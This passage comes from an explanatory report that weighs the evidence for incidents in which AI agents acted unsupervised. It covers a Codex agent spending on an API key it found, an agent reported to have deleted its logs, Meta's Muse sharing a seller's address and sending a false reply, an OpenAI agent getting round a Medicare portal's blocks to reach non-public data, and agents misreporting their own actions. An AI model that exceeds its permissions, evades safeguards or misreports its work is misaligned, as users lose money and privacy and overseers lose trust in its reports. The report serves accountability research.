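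The order of events is less clear. According to the post, the session reached its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts to get around it. But the line numbers dev112 cites from the saved transcript suggest that the scripts came first. The first draft of a script starts on line 1, the session is waiting for API responses around line 1,100, and the limit message appears at the end, from line 4,434. It would also be strange for the model to write code after the allowance had run out, since writing code uses up the allowance. In a later reply, dev112 says the main session did stop at the limit and the charges came from the scripts, which ran as separate programs.

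The simplest explanation is that the agent chose the metered API earlier, perhaps because a script can process thousands of images quickly, and that the scripts then kept running on their own. However, dev112 says the scripts came after the limit, and the saved transcript may not be in chronological order. Either way, the agent used a paid service that nobody had asked it to use.

The developer, dev112, had told Codex not to use the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the metered API, because they never planned to use it. They had also assumed that Codex would ask before spending money, as Claude Code always had in their years of using it.

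Someone on the forum pointed out that when one method fails, such as a way of connecting to GitHub, Codex often tries another, and users generally want it to. The developer agreed that the same behaviour was probably behind the incident, except that none of the GitHub methods costs money. Another commenter called the incident a governance gap, in which access to a key had in effect become permission to spend. That seems fair, since nothing in the .env file distinguishes keys the agent may use from keys that just happen to be there.

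The developer found out from the billing page. The metered calls came from Python scripts that the agent had run, so they did not appear in Codex's own request log. A user who checked that log would have found nothing unusual.

### Multiplying sub-agents

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, and that a session with four sub-agents uses 300,000 to 900,000 on the same task. He estimates that the larger session costs $9 to $27. This is probably too high, because he seems to have priced every token at the output rate of $30 per million, and most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper.

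Four agents can use more than four times as many tokens as one, partly because each sub-agent may start with its parent's full history. Codex works this way by default, according to *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A sub-agent that only has to check one file may therefore reread a long conversation at every step. Sub-agents can also multiply the budget. The catalogue of overruns includes "delegation leaks", and in Vaughan's example, three sub-agents each spend the parent's whole budget.

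The most extreme report of this kind concerns a Codex user who, on 10 July 2026, asked the agent to check a product's user interface. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent created 826 child tasks from that single prompt. The agent switched to a more powerful model without asking, and the work spread from the interface to servers, login systems, audits and releases. The user was running an early test (alpha) version of the software.

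Cross calls the $78,000 an estimate and cites no invoice or card statement, although the headline implies that someone paid it. The article gives a token count for only one group of 104 child tasks, which had logged about 147.9 billion "local token counters". The software keeps these counts on the user's computer, and they don't show what OpenAI charged.

Steinberger's bill provides a check on the estimate. He said his 603 billion tokens would have cost about $300,000 without the faster processing he had chosen, or about 50 cents per million. At that rate, 147.9 billion tokens would cost about $74,000. This is close enough to $78,000 to suggest that someone calculated the estimate by multiplying the token counts by an API price, though Cross doesn't explain the method.

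Token counters of this sort can be very misleading. In the forum thread *GPT-5.6*, another Codex user reported 9.31 billion "billed tokens" but later withdrew that description because 97.9% of them were cached replay, which is text the system had already processed and was reusing. If 104 sub-agents each inherit the same history, the counters may well count it 104 times, and again at every step. The count is also suspiciously high for the number of agents, because Steinberger's fleet of about 100 took a week to use that many tokens.

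Cross doesn't say how the user was paying, which affects how plausible a $78,000 bill is. A $200-a-month subscription provides usage worth roughly $5,000 to $6,000 at API prices, according to Tom's Hardware, so a subscriber should have reached the limit long before $78,000 unless they kept buying credits. A user with an API key would have an invoice showing what OpenAI charged. Until someone produces one, $78,000 is best read as a guess at what the tokens would have cost, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI billed it.

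The evidence that the agent deleted most of its own logs is similarly weak. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads, but they contained only metadata, such as titles and dates, and no record of what the agent did. A fault in the software, which was an alpha release, could also have removed the missing files. The count of 826 tasks is easier to believe than the price or the deletion, because a list of tasks could survive without their contents.

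### How the cost of a loop grows

An agent sends a total of *nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps, according to the formula for the agent loop. Here *P* is the length of the first prompt and *d* is the number of tokens each step adds. The second term is the sum 0 + *d* + 2*d* + … + (*n* − 1)*d*.

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step sends 41.8 million input tokens over 200 steps. The first prompt, sent 200 times, accounts for 2 million of these, and the added tokens, resent at every later step, account for 39.8 million. The input would cost $167 at $4 per million tokens and $209 at GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $5. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, its output adds only $3 over the whole run.

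The table shows what happens when the run gets longer or several agents share the work. The last column assumes that the host charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, though actual discounts vary.

| Run | Input tokens | Cost at $5 per million | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 200 steps | 41.8 million | $209 | $23 |
| One agent, 400 steps | 163.6 million | $818 | $85 |
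| Four agents, 200 steps each | 167.2 million | $836 | $91 |
| Four agents, 50 steps each | 11.8 million | $59 | $8 |
| Four agents, 50 steps each, starting with 200,000 tokens of history | 49.8 million | $249 | $30 |

Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, but doubling the number of steps still nearly quadruples the cost, because the host charges for the old text again at every step, though at a lower rate. An agent that is stuck all night therefore costs much more than twice what it would if someone stopped it halfway through.

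Four parallel agents that split 200 steps between them cost less than one agent that does them all, because each keeps a shorter record. The saving disappears if they all start with a copy of a long history, as in the last row, or if each one repeats the whole job.

The formula overstates the cost of very long runs. By step 400 the prompt in this example would contain 808,000 tokens, and many agents would have compacted the record well before that. If compaction cut the prompt to 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 200,000, the 400 steps would take about 41 million tokens and cost $204 before caching, instead of $818. With repeated compaction, the cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, so an agent stuck in a loop would cost about the same every hour until someone stopped it or the money ran out.

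Albergotti's charges looked roughly like that. With compaction and caching, each step in this example costs about 6 cents, so a $5 top-up pays for around 80 steps. Twenty top-ups a day would cover about one step a minute. His agent's settings are unknown, but at these rates one ordinary agent could have produced his bill without any fault in OpenAI's charging.

In the $453 case, the scripts instead sent separate requests that averaged about 29,000 input tokens and cost 24 cents each. The requests carried no growing record, so the total cost rose in proportion to the number of images and videos in the batch.

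### Bills from stolen keys

Charges on stolen keys fall outside this category, but they can look the same on an invoice. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in 2026 criminals used stolen access to run AI models on companies' cloud accounts, sometimes at a cost of more than $100,000 a day, and that some bills reached $1 million before the companies cut off the access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and passed the access to a service that resold it. Small firms are also vulnerable. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge in one day. The purpose of the calls is a better clue to theft than the size of the bill or how fast it grows, since a runaway agent can also spend thousands of dollars before the billing data catches up. A runaway agent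 is usually still working on something its owner asked for, whereas a thief's calls are unrelated to the owner's work. At METR, an AI research organisation, an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits worth an estimated $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

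## How have agents exposed personal data and credentials?

Agents are only one of the places from which home addresses, private messages, company files and API keys can leak. A thief who gets an API key can use it to run up a bill for its owner. In some cases an agent disclosed data while doing the task its user had given it. In others it read or published something the task didn't call for. In many other cases, people left an agent's stored data open to outsiders and the agent did nothing at all. Headlines tend to describe all of these as agents "leaking" data, which hides who or what exposed it.

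### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's assistant Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that he had entered his home address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. One item was a Logitech keyboard, listed at CA$15 according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes the screenshots Robb posted.

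In the chat, Muse told a buyer where to collect the keyboard. The buyer said he would try to come that night, and later specified between 8 and 10 pm. He reached Robb's building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned of the visit only when Muse reported it to him late that night.

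The false reply may have kept the buyer waiting for those last eleven minutes. It isn't clear whether the model wrote it or the software sent a preset answer. In a message quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse called it "my auto-reply" and proposed to stop such replies from claiming that Robb was home "when I can't verify that". Nothing suggests that Muse knew where Robb was.

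Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account, and none of the reports suggests that he had approved that message either. Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it replied that it would. But Muse didn't always follow his instructions. On another listing, it suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error but didn't comment further, according to the Los Angeles Times.

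Most of this account comes from Robb, and NDTV Profit notes that his screenshots don't establish why Muse acted as it did. But Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong, and the company hasn't disputed the visit or the messages in any report. Robb learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permission he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile.

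Some accounts of the incident overstate what the screenshots show. TechRadar reported that Muse told the buyer to arrive while Robb was away, but in the screenshots the buyer chose the time. Robb wrote that Muse had told "people" his address, but the screenshots show only one buyer.

The buyer had driven 30 minutes for nothing, though he and Robb later made amends. Robb lives in an apartment building with security and said it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps but would consider turning it back on.

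### Useful disclosures that break an expectation

Muse needed Robb's address to complete the sale because the buyer had to know where to collect the keyboard. A rule that an agent may share only what its task requires would therefore have allowed Muse to share the address.

Robb objected to when and on what terms the buyer got his address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or passing on the address. At that point a seller would normally settle the price, decide whether the buyer seemed trustworthy and pick a time when he would be in. Sending the buyer the address would have been unremarkable if Robb had agreed to it first.

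Arntz warns that an agent allowed to answer messages by itself may stretch that permission and give out private details or agree to a meeting on the user's behalf. A friend looking after the listing would probably have phoned Robb first without being told to.

Robb had some reason to expect that a buyer would learn his address, because he typed it into a field for pickup locations and chose "always allow". On the settings alone, Meta has a case that he agreed to share it. But Robb thought the setting meant that Muse could work in Marketplace, and he warned that others could misread it in the same way. Permission to reply to buyers also didn't cover the false statement in the 9:27 message.

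Meta designed Muse to ask for approval before more sensitive actions and go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes prompts it to ask for authorisation, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex.

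A street address is hard to sort this way. Sellers routinely share one for a Marketplace pickup, but it is also one of the more sensitive things a stranger can learn about someone. Whether to share it depends on whether the seller has settled on the buyer and pickup time, so software that classifies actions by the type of data involved will get some cases wrong.

An agent may violate the privacy expectations of people other than its user. Rivera told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that an agent reading an inbox also reads messages from friends and family, even if they never agreed to it. Similarly, Gaskell handed over logs containing reporters' emails, which they presumably had not expected a competitor to read.

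### The forum reply at Meta

An agent can also cause data to be exposed without disclosing any itself. In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and after an employee acted on it, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to access. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report.

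The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. No one outside Meta could have checked this claim.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who followed its advice could have avoided the problem by making other checks. The statement appears in AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge. Clayton's point about the engineer seems fair, but it shifts attention away from the agent's unapproved post.

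The agent's only unapproved action was posting the reply. A person then made the change that exposed the data, so the case is similar to a chatbot giving a wrong answer. The lack of approval matters most if the engineer who had asked for the analysis would have read it before it was posted and caught the mistake. The Verge noted that it wasn't clear whether this engineer had planned to publish the answer anyway. If the engineer had planned to, a confirmation step might not have prevented the exposure.

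Summaries of the case often overstate the agent's role. Gupta's headline, *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data*, blames the agent for the leak, although the article explains that an employee followed its advice. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) links the bad advice directly to the exposure without mentioning the employee. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, described the case more accurately in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, saying that the agent hadn't needed privileged access, only "a human to trust its output".

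### Reading what nobody asked for

Other agents have accessed data outside their task. Business Insider has published two such accounts about Instinct, the assistant that emailed from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account. In one, it took a login code from a user's inbox and then misreported how it had logged in.

Services email login codes to check that the person logging in controls the mailbox, but an agent that can read the mailbox can also pass this check. Someone who connects an email account so that an assistant can sort messages may therefore have also given it a way into other accounts that send codes there.

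In the other account, a document "crossed into" a different user's chat. That claim is disputed, and even if it is accurate, an agent may not have caused it. When a company keeps many customers' data on its own servers, an ordinary software fault can show one customer's data to another without any tool call.

The misreported login is a problem in itself because users who want to know how an agent got access to something will often ask the agent. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., asked Muse after it sent him a notification suggesting that his messages with a podcast colleague about new iPhones would make a good column. Muse also highlighted a message from his editor about having a column ready by Monday. Aten hadn't asked for any of this and remembered refusing Muse access to his messages.

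Muse told Aten that the information came from notifications, not from the messages themselves. TechRadar's *Meta Muse leste en forfatters private meldinger uten tillatelse* reports that he then found message syncing switched on and complete up to row 187,462 of his message database. He didn't know how many messages that represented, but it is far more than a few recent notifications would explain, so Muse's answer was probably wrong. TechRadar calls the answer a lie, but a simpler explanation is that the model produced a plausible answer without any record to base it on.

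It is less clear how the syncing was turned on. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that it is entirely opt-in and that users have to enable both Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither permission. He may have forgotten doing so during setup, or the app may have a fault, but nothing published so far establishes which. Apple has since announced new Mac controls on agents' access to apps such as mail and messages, without naming any product.

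Around the time of Muse's launch, a Meta employee had described a similar problem in internal posts that Reuters reviewed. The employee said an agent had bypassed guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos when it was only asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Reuters doesn't say who saw the photos, and Meta didn't respond to its questions about the posts. The posts are better evidence of a weakness in the product than of harm to a customer.

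### The Medicare statistics portal

An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of public models, went much further outside its task. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it was researching public spending on medicine and tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

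Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that the Medicare portal had repeatedly blocked the OpenAI agent before it found a way around. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports contrary evidence from a review of archived copies of the website. The site's own code directed visitors to an endpoint (an address where software accepts requests) that required no login. The agent might simply have gone where the site sent it. A former chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

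OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities makes that innocent explanation less likely. Its security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

An open endpoint would explain why the agent needed no password, but not why it wrote a file to a government server while looking up statistics. Services Australia, which runs the portal, also confirmed a vulnerability. The agent probably reached an interface that was open to anyone and then used a flaw in it, which would make both accounts partly right. The refusals that Albanese described are harder to verify, because neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

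There is no sign that the Medicare breach leaked medical records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) cites the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal held no individual claims, benefit payments, bank details or medical histories. OpenAI said that its own review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Marles's statement is the stronger reassurance because the agent could not have taken records that the portal didn't hold.

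According to OpenAI, the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". That description is generous if, according to the later timeline, one of those websites had just rejected the agent's attempts to get non-public data.

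Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The Australian government might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't searched its own records.

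### A key in a public web page

Coding agents can expose credentials without breaking into any system. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a physician describes building a medical app with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The app used Google's Gemini models, so it needed an API key. The physician wasn't a professional developer and had told the agent to flag unsafe practices and propose safer alternatives. The agent had confirmed these instructions in writing.

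The settings for Vite, a tool that packages a website's code for browsers, exposed the secret key. The "define" option replaces a name in the code with a fixed value when Vite builds the site. Here the name stood for the key, so Vite wrote the key into a file that visitors' browsers download, where anyone could read it. Someone copied the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. In the $453 Codex case, by contrast, the agent itself had used a key it found.

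The agent and the physician share responsibility for the exposure. The agent produced the faulty settings, but the physician accepts responsibility for putting the site online without understanding what it contained. Such approval is a weak check, and the physician had been relying on the agent to make up for it.

The physician offered to share records of the incident but didn't include a bill in the post, and the code shown is only "representative" of the original. The exposure is believable, because settings like those would publish a key this way, but the amount billed is less certain. According to the post, the incident involved no patient data.

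### Stored data that people left open

The largest numbers in this area are for OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet can reach. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 of them on 31 January 2026. By default, OpenClaw's control page is available only on the computer that runs it, and the project's documentation recommends protected connections for remote access. Many operators put the page on the open internet anyway, for convenience.

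The figure is a count of control pages that Censys found by searching for titles from the project's earlier names, such as "Clawdbot Control". It doesn't measure how many installations leaked data, because most of those found still required an access token. An outsider could see that these installations existed and try to guess the token, but couldn't read the owner's files without it. The count may also be too low, because a scan misses installations behind other servers.

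The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* gives a much smaller number, just over 1,800, but says these installations leaked sensitive data, including API keys. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't explain where the number comes from. Quoting the larger figure as a count of leaks overstates what Censys found by an unknown amount, possibly more than tenfold.

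The same entry classes the exposure as an AI incident and gives the agent's "autonomous operation" as the reason it got past companies' defences. That explains an open control page poorly, because a person decided to put the page on the internet, and it would be just as exposed if the agent had never made a tool call. Robb's address, by contrast, reached the buyer only because Muse sent it. An exposed installation is therefore more like a company database that someone forgot to protect with a password, and it doesn't count as an unsupervised action.

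Agents didn't cause this sort of carelessness, but their spread has probably made it more harmful. People understandably count these exposures as harm caused by agents, because the data belongs to an agent and is unusually valuable to a thief, since it can combine private messages with credentials for several accounts. An agent could be responsible in some cases, if it opened its own control page to the internet without supervision while setting up a server, but a scan from outside can't show who changed the setting.

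The exposure of the database of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, belongs in the same group. The people who ran the site were responsible for who could read the database, and the agents that posted there had no part in setting that access. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to Gupta.

Warnings about OpenClaw also tend to group open installations with attacks. Cisco's researchers said that thieves could steal its keys through "prompt injection or unsecured endpoints". Prompt injection works through the agent, whereas an unsecured endpoint lets an outsider in without involving it. Cisco also tested a third-party OpenClaw skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which had reached the top of the public repository, and found instructions that silently sent data to an outside server. Whoever wrote the skill planted those instructions, so any data taken this way would be stolen,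 even though the agent itself would have sent it.

In the theft at METR, the attacker reached the agent through an exposed dashboard that had no login. Requiring a login would probably have stopped the theft, regardless of how the agent responded to requests for its key.

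## How far can the published accounts be trusted?

Most of these cases depend on one person's word, because the documents that could settle them, such as invoices, server logs and sent mail, are usually private. Kumar and colleagues admit a case to their registry of agent failures only if they can retrieve a source and quote the words that establish the event. They rate 457 of their 487 records as high-confidence and the other 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. They exclude another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve any support for them.

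This rule removes rumours, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that someone made a claim. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Grades of evidence

Published logs and invoices are the best evidence because outsiders can check the figures against each other. For example, the token counts in the $453 Codex case fit the model's list price. A screenshot is weaker evidence than an exported record. The Tom's Guide article *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* describes openly sold tools for making fake payment dashboards. People use these tools to invent income, but a fake bill would be no harder to make.

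The next strongest evidence is an interview that a named victim gives to a news organisation, since a reporter can ask questions and request the messages. Some victims also make themselves look careless, which people rarely do in invented stories. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, called it a "rookie mistake", according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. A victim's own posts are slightly weaker evidence than an interview. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin revealed the Replit database deletion in his own posts, as Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Sensitive Data Despite Explicit Instructions* reports.

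A company's confirmation that an incident happened is strong evidence, because the company would usually prefer that it hadn't. The company's explanation of the cause is much less reliable. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had disrupted a cost-tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the problem was a misconfigured role, which could have happened with any developer tool. Both accounts could be true, since an agent with the wrong permissions can still do the damage. ICAEW introduces the story by saying that Kiro took Amazon's cloud computing service out of commission, but then describes a much smaller event.

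When a vendor describes an incident at an unnamed client, nobody outside the vendor can check the account. MetaCTO says it handled the failures listed in *AI Agent Failures We've Seen* in the six months before publication, and it presents them alongside the fixes it recommends, but it doesn't name the clients. Mandiant's report of the $50,000 accounting agent can't be checked for the same reason.

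Anonymous posts are even weaker evidence. In *The $3,400 mistake*, Valiukas retells a Reddit user's story of an agent that met a captcha (a test meant to block bots) and assumed its internet address was banned. It then bought a new paid connection every 45 seconds for 14 hours. That makes 1,120 purchases at about $3 each, which fits the stated range of $2 to $5. The figures are consistent, but someone inventing the story could have made them so.

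The table grades each case by the best evidence for its central claim.

| Case | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Codex scripts that cost $453 | Billing figures and transcript details | The developer uses a pseudonym, and the order of events is unclear |
| Muse and the keyboard sale | Named victim, with screenshots | Why Muse acted as it did |
| Boyd's 500 messages | Named victim | No published cause |
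| Albergotti's $500 in top-ups | Named victim | The explanation came from Codex |
| Instinct's email from Stanton's account | Named victim | Why the assistant sent it |
| Melbourne gym waiting list | Named victim, with the agent's messages | The removal depends on what the agent reported |
| Replit database deletion | Named victim's posts | The story began with one person's account |
| Medicare statistics portal | Company and government confirmation | No published agent logs |
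| Meta forum reply | Company confirmation | Whether the engineer meant to post the answer |
| $50,000 accounting agent | Unnamed client in a vendor's report | No client name or invoice |
| DN42 server bill | Bystander's account, with an anonymous operator | No breakdown of the bill |
| $78,000 Codex session | Unnamed user | An estimate, with no invoice |
| $47,000 agent loop | A seller's own account | No invoice, and the weekly costs don't add up |
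| $1.6 million weekend | None | Probably an illustration |
| 5,000 prospects | None | No company, date or source |

The evidence for a single case can vary widely in quality. Anyone could read the DN42 agent's requests on the network's code-hosting site, for instance, but not its operator's bill.

### The $47,000 loop

This story began as a post by the engineer Teja Kusireddy on Towards AI, a publication on the blogging site Medium. The website Tech Startups reported his account on 14 November 2025, according to Goryachev. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original post. A company called GetOnStack ran four agents that helped users research market data. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

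The agents cost $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team stopped them. Those figures add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than $47,000. The loop can't account for the difference. If it ended in the fourth week after 11 days, it started in the second week at the earliest, and those three weeks cost $25,531 in total. GetOnStack later built monitoring and safeguards that cost about $800 a month to run, which is also far too little to fill the gap. There may be an innocent explanation, such as charges that arrived later, but ZenML doesn't mention the discrepancy.

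GetOnStack also used its post to promote its planned platform, which would set spending limits automatically, and to describe a private test with 50 teams. ZenML warns readers about the promotion and the lack of independent checks.

A loop of this kind probably did happen, because agents often repeat themselves. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which repeated steps were the most common failure, at 15.7%. However, this finding is not evidence for the amount.

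Later versions added detail but no evidence. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia writes "That number is real" and cites only the Medium post and the Tech Startups article. He notes that the Medium post never gave the agents roles such as analysis or verification, but then quotes the verifier asking the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2", without giving a source. In his version the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice, while in RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* they found it on a dashboard.

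Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, says the loop began in November 2025, the month the press coverage appeared. Pixelfield retells the story without names, as a "familiar tale", and puts the total at about £40,000, or about $52,000 at the exchange rate implied by its figure for the fourth week.

### The $1.6 million weekend

SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, published in March 2026, opens with an enterprise whose contract-review service costs $1.58 per document. On a Friday evening an agent hits a timeout and starts retrying. By Monday it has processed the same document a thousand times, and "across a batch of a thousand contracts" the bill reaches $1.6 million.

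The $1.58 million bill in the SD Times article looks much more like an illustration than a report, though it isn't impossible. The article gives no company, date or source for it, and the account starts in the present tense, as a worked example would. The total is simply $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000. For the bill to be real, all thousand contracts would have had to get stuck in the same way, and the service would have had to process more than four documents a second all weekend, each with several passes through a language model. SD Times is partly to blame for the confusion, because the article never labels the example as hypothetical.

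Zuplo's *API Cost Protection* then turned the story into an event that "happened in early 2026". Zuplo sells a gateway that can limit requests and spending. Its article opens with one agent retrying a $1.58 call "over a thousand times", which would cost about $1,600, not $1.6 million. The summary in daily.dev's *The $1.6 Million Weekend* makes the same thousandfold error by leaving out the batch of contracts. Zuplo also presents the story alongside a three-developer Mexican start-up's $82,314 bill from a stolen API key, which The Register had reported as a real case, so readers could easily assume that both stories are equally well supported.

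### The 5,000 prospects

AgentAtlas, a site with guides to AI agents, describes a "widely-reported" incident at a mid-sized software company. Over six hours, the company's sales agent supposedly sent inappropriate emails to roughly 5,000 prospective customers, including one that wrongly referred to the recipient's recent personal loss. Staff then took another 30 minutes to turn the agent off. The page doesn't name the company or the agent platform, or link to any of the "public reporting" it mentions. It places the incident "this week" but is undated, and it appears to be the only account.

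The page's account of an agent sending 5,000 bad emails in six hours is suspiciously convenient. In it, the company had turned off human approval, sending limits, content filters and audit logs, and the page goes on to recommend most of the same safeguards along with its own safety guide. The page also says that without logs "you can't diagnose what went wrong", yet it confidently diagnoses a failure at a company that kept none. There is no good reason to believe that this happened, even though an agent could send emails at that rate, about 14 a minute, so the incident should not count as a documented case.

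### How weak stories come to look strong

Republished articles can make one account look like several. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, tells the GetOnStack story in the first person, beginning "We deployed a four‑agent LangChain system". The author's profile describes it as the official platform of a data research centre at Tsinghua University, so a reader could think a second company had run up the same bill. Only a notice at the bottom identifies the article as a republished summary. *The $1.6 Million Weekend* (2026), a blog post, likewise reproduced the text of the SD Times article under the heading "Breaking News".

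Coverage in respected outlets doesn't always mean anyone checked the story. Forbes and Wired both wrote about RentAHuman, a site where agents supposedly hired people for physical tasks. The German newspaper Die Zeit later found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026).

Many of these stories come from people who sell safeguards. The stories may still be true, since people who fix runaway agents are likely to see more of them than anyone else. But sellers benefit from publicizing large losses that their products would have prevented. Carpenter works through the $47,000 case as if the team had used his company's spending tool, and concludes that the damage would have been $50. Valiukas ends his article by offering a free call about his services.

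Some reported amounts were never billed. The $78,000 attributed to a Codex session seems to be what its tokens would have cost at API prices. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads from OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives another example of a list-price estimate. New Scientist estimated that one of OpenAI's mathematical results cost about $15 million at list price, while the company's researcher Noam Brown confirmed only that it "cost millions". OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the actual cost could have been much lower. A retelling that left out "at list price" would present the estimate as the amount OpenAI spent.

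Readers who mistake an invented character for a real person may count the same incident or study twice. TinyFish published an interview with a "Dr. Artemis 'Artie' Deadlock", who keeps a framed $47,000 cloud bill from January 2025 for 11 days of agents talking in a loop. The name is almost certainly a joke, since a deadlock is a programming fault in which processes wait for each other forever, but the page doesn't label the interview as fiction. Its footnote for the bill links to the original Towards AI post. Deadlock also claims to have analysed 1,642 runs with failure rates of 41% to 86.7%, which closely matches the published study that Meiklejohn summarises.

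### What agents report about themselves

When something goes wrong, the user often asks the agent why. If the prompt still contains the tool calls, the answer may describe them accurately. But compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the prompt with a summary, may have dropped them, and the reason for an action may never have been in the prompt.

An agent deleted a database at a company called PocketOS, causing an outage of more than 30 hours, and then produced what Sumsub (2026) describes as a confession. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote, adding that it had guessed instead of checking. The outage makes the deletion easy to confirm, but it doesn't show whether the agent guessed. A model asked about a failure will readily produce an apology and an explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct. Even reasoning that a model writes before it acts can be misleading.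 In the study Meiklejohn summarises, mismatches between stated reasoning and action accounted for 13.2% of failures.

Agents also describe things that can't have happened. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who set up a company staffed by agents, asked them about their weekend. One said it had spent Saturday morning hiking at Point Reyes, and several others told hiking stories of their own, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

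An agent can therefore admit to something it didn't do, just as Muse probably gave a false account of how it had learned about a user's messages. This matters for the Melbourne gym case, where the main evidence that someone lost their place is the agent's own message. The gym's booking records would be much better evidence.

### Cases that stay private

Such losses may be common even if the famous stories are doubtful. RapidFlow Automation asserts, without evidence, that most teams "quietly absorb these losses". Companies do have reasons to stay quiet, because disclosing a failure can worry customers, invite legal claims and reveal weak points to attackers. The public learned of the Meta forum incident, for example, from internal messages.

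A security firm may leave a client unnamed in its report for confidentiality, but that can't explain why AgentAtlas omits its sources for an incident it calls widely reported.

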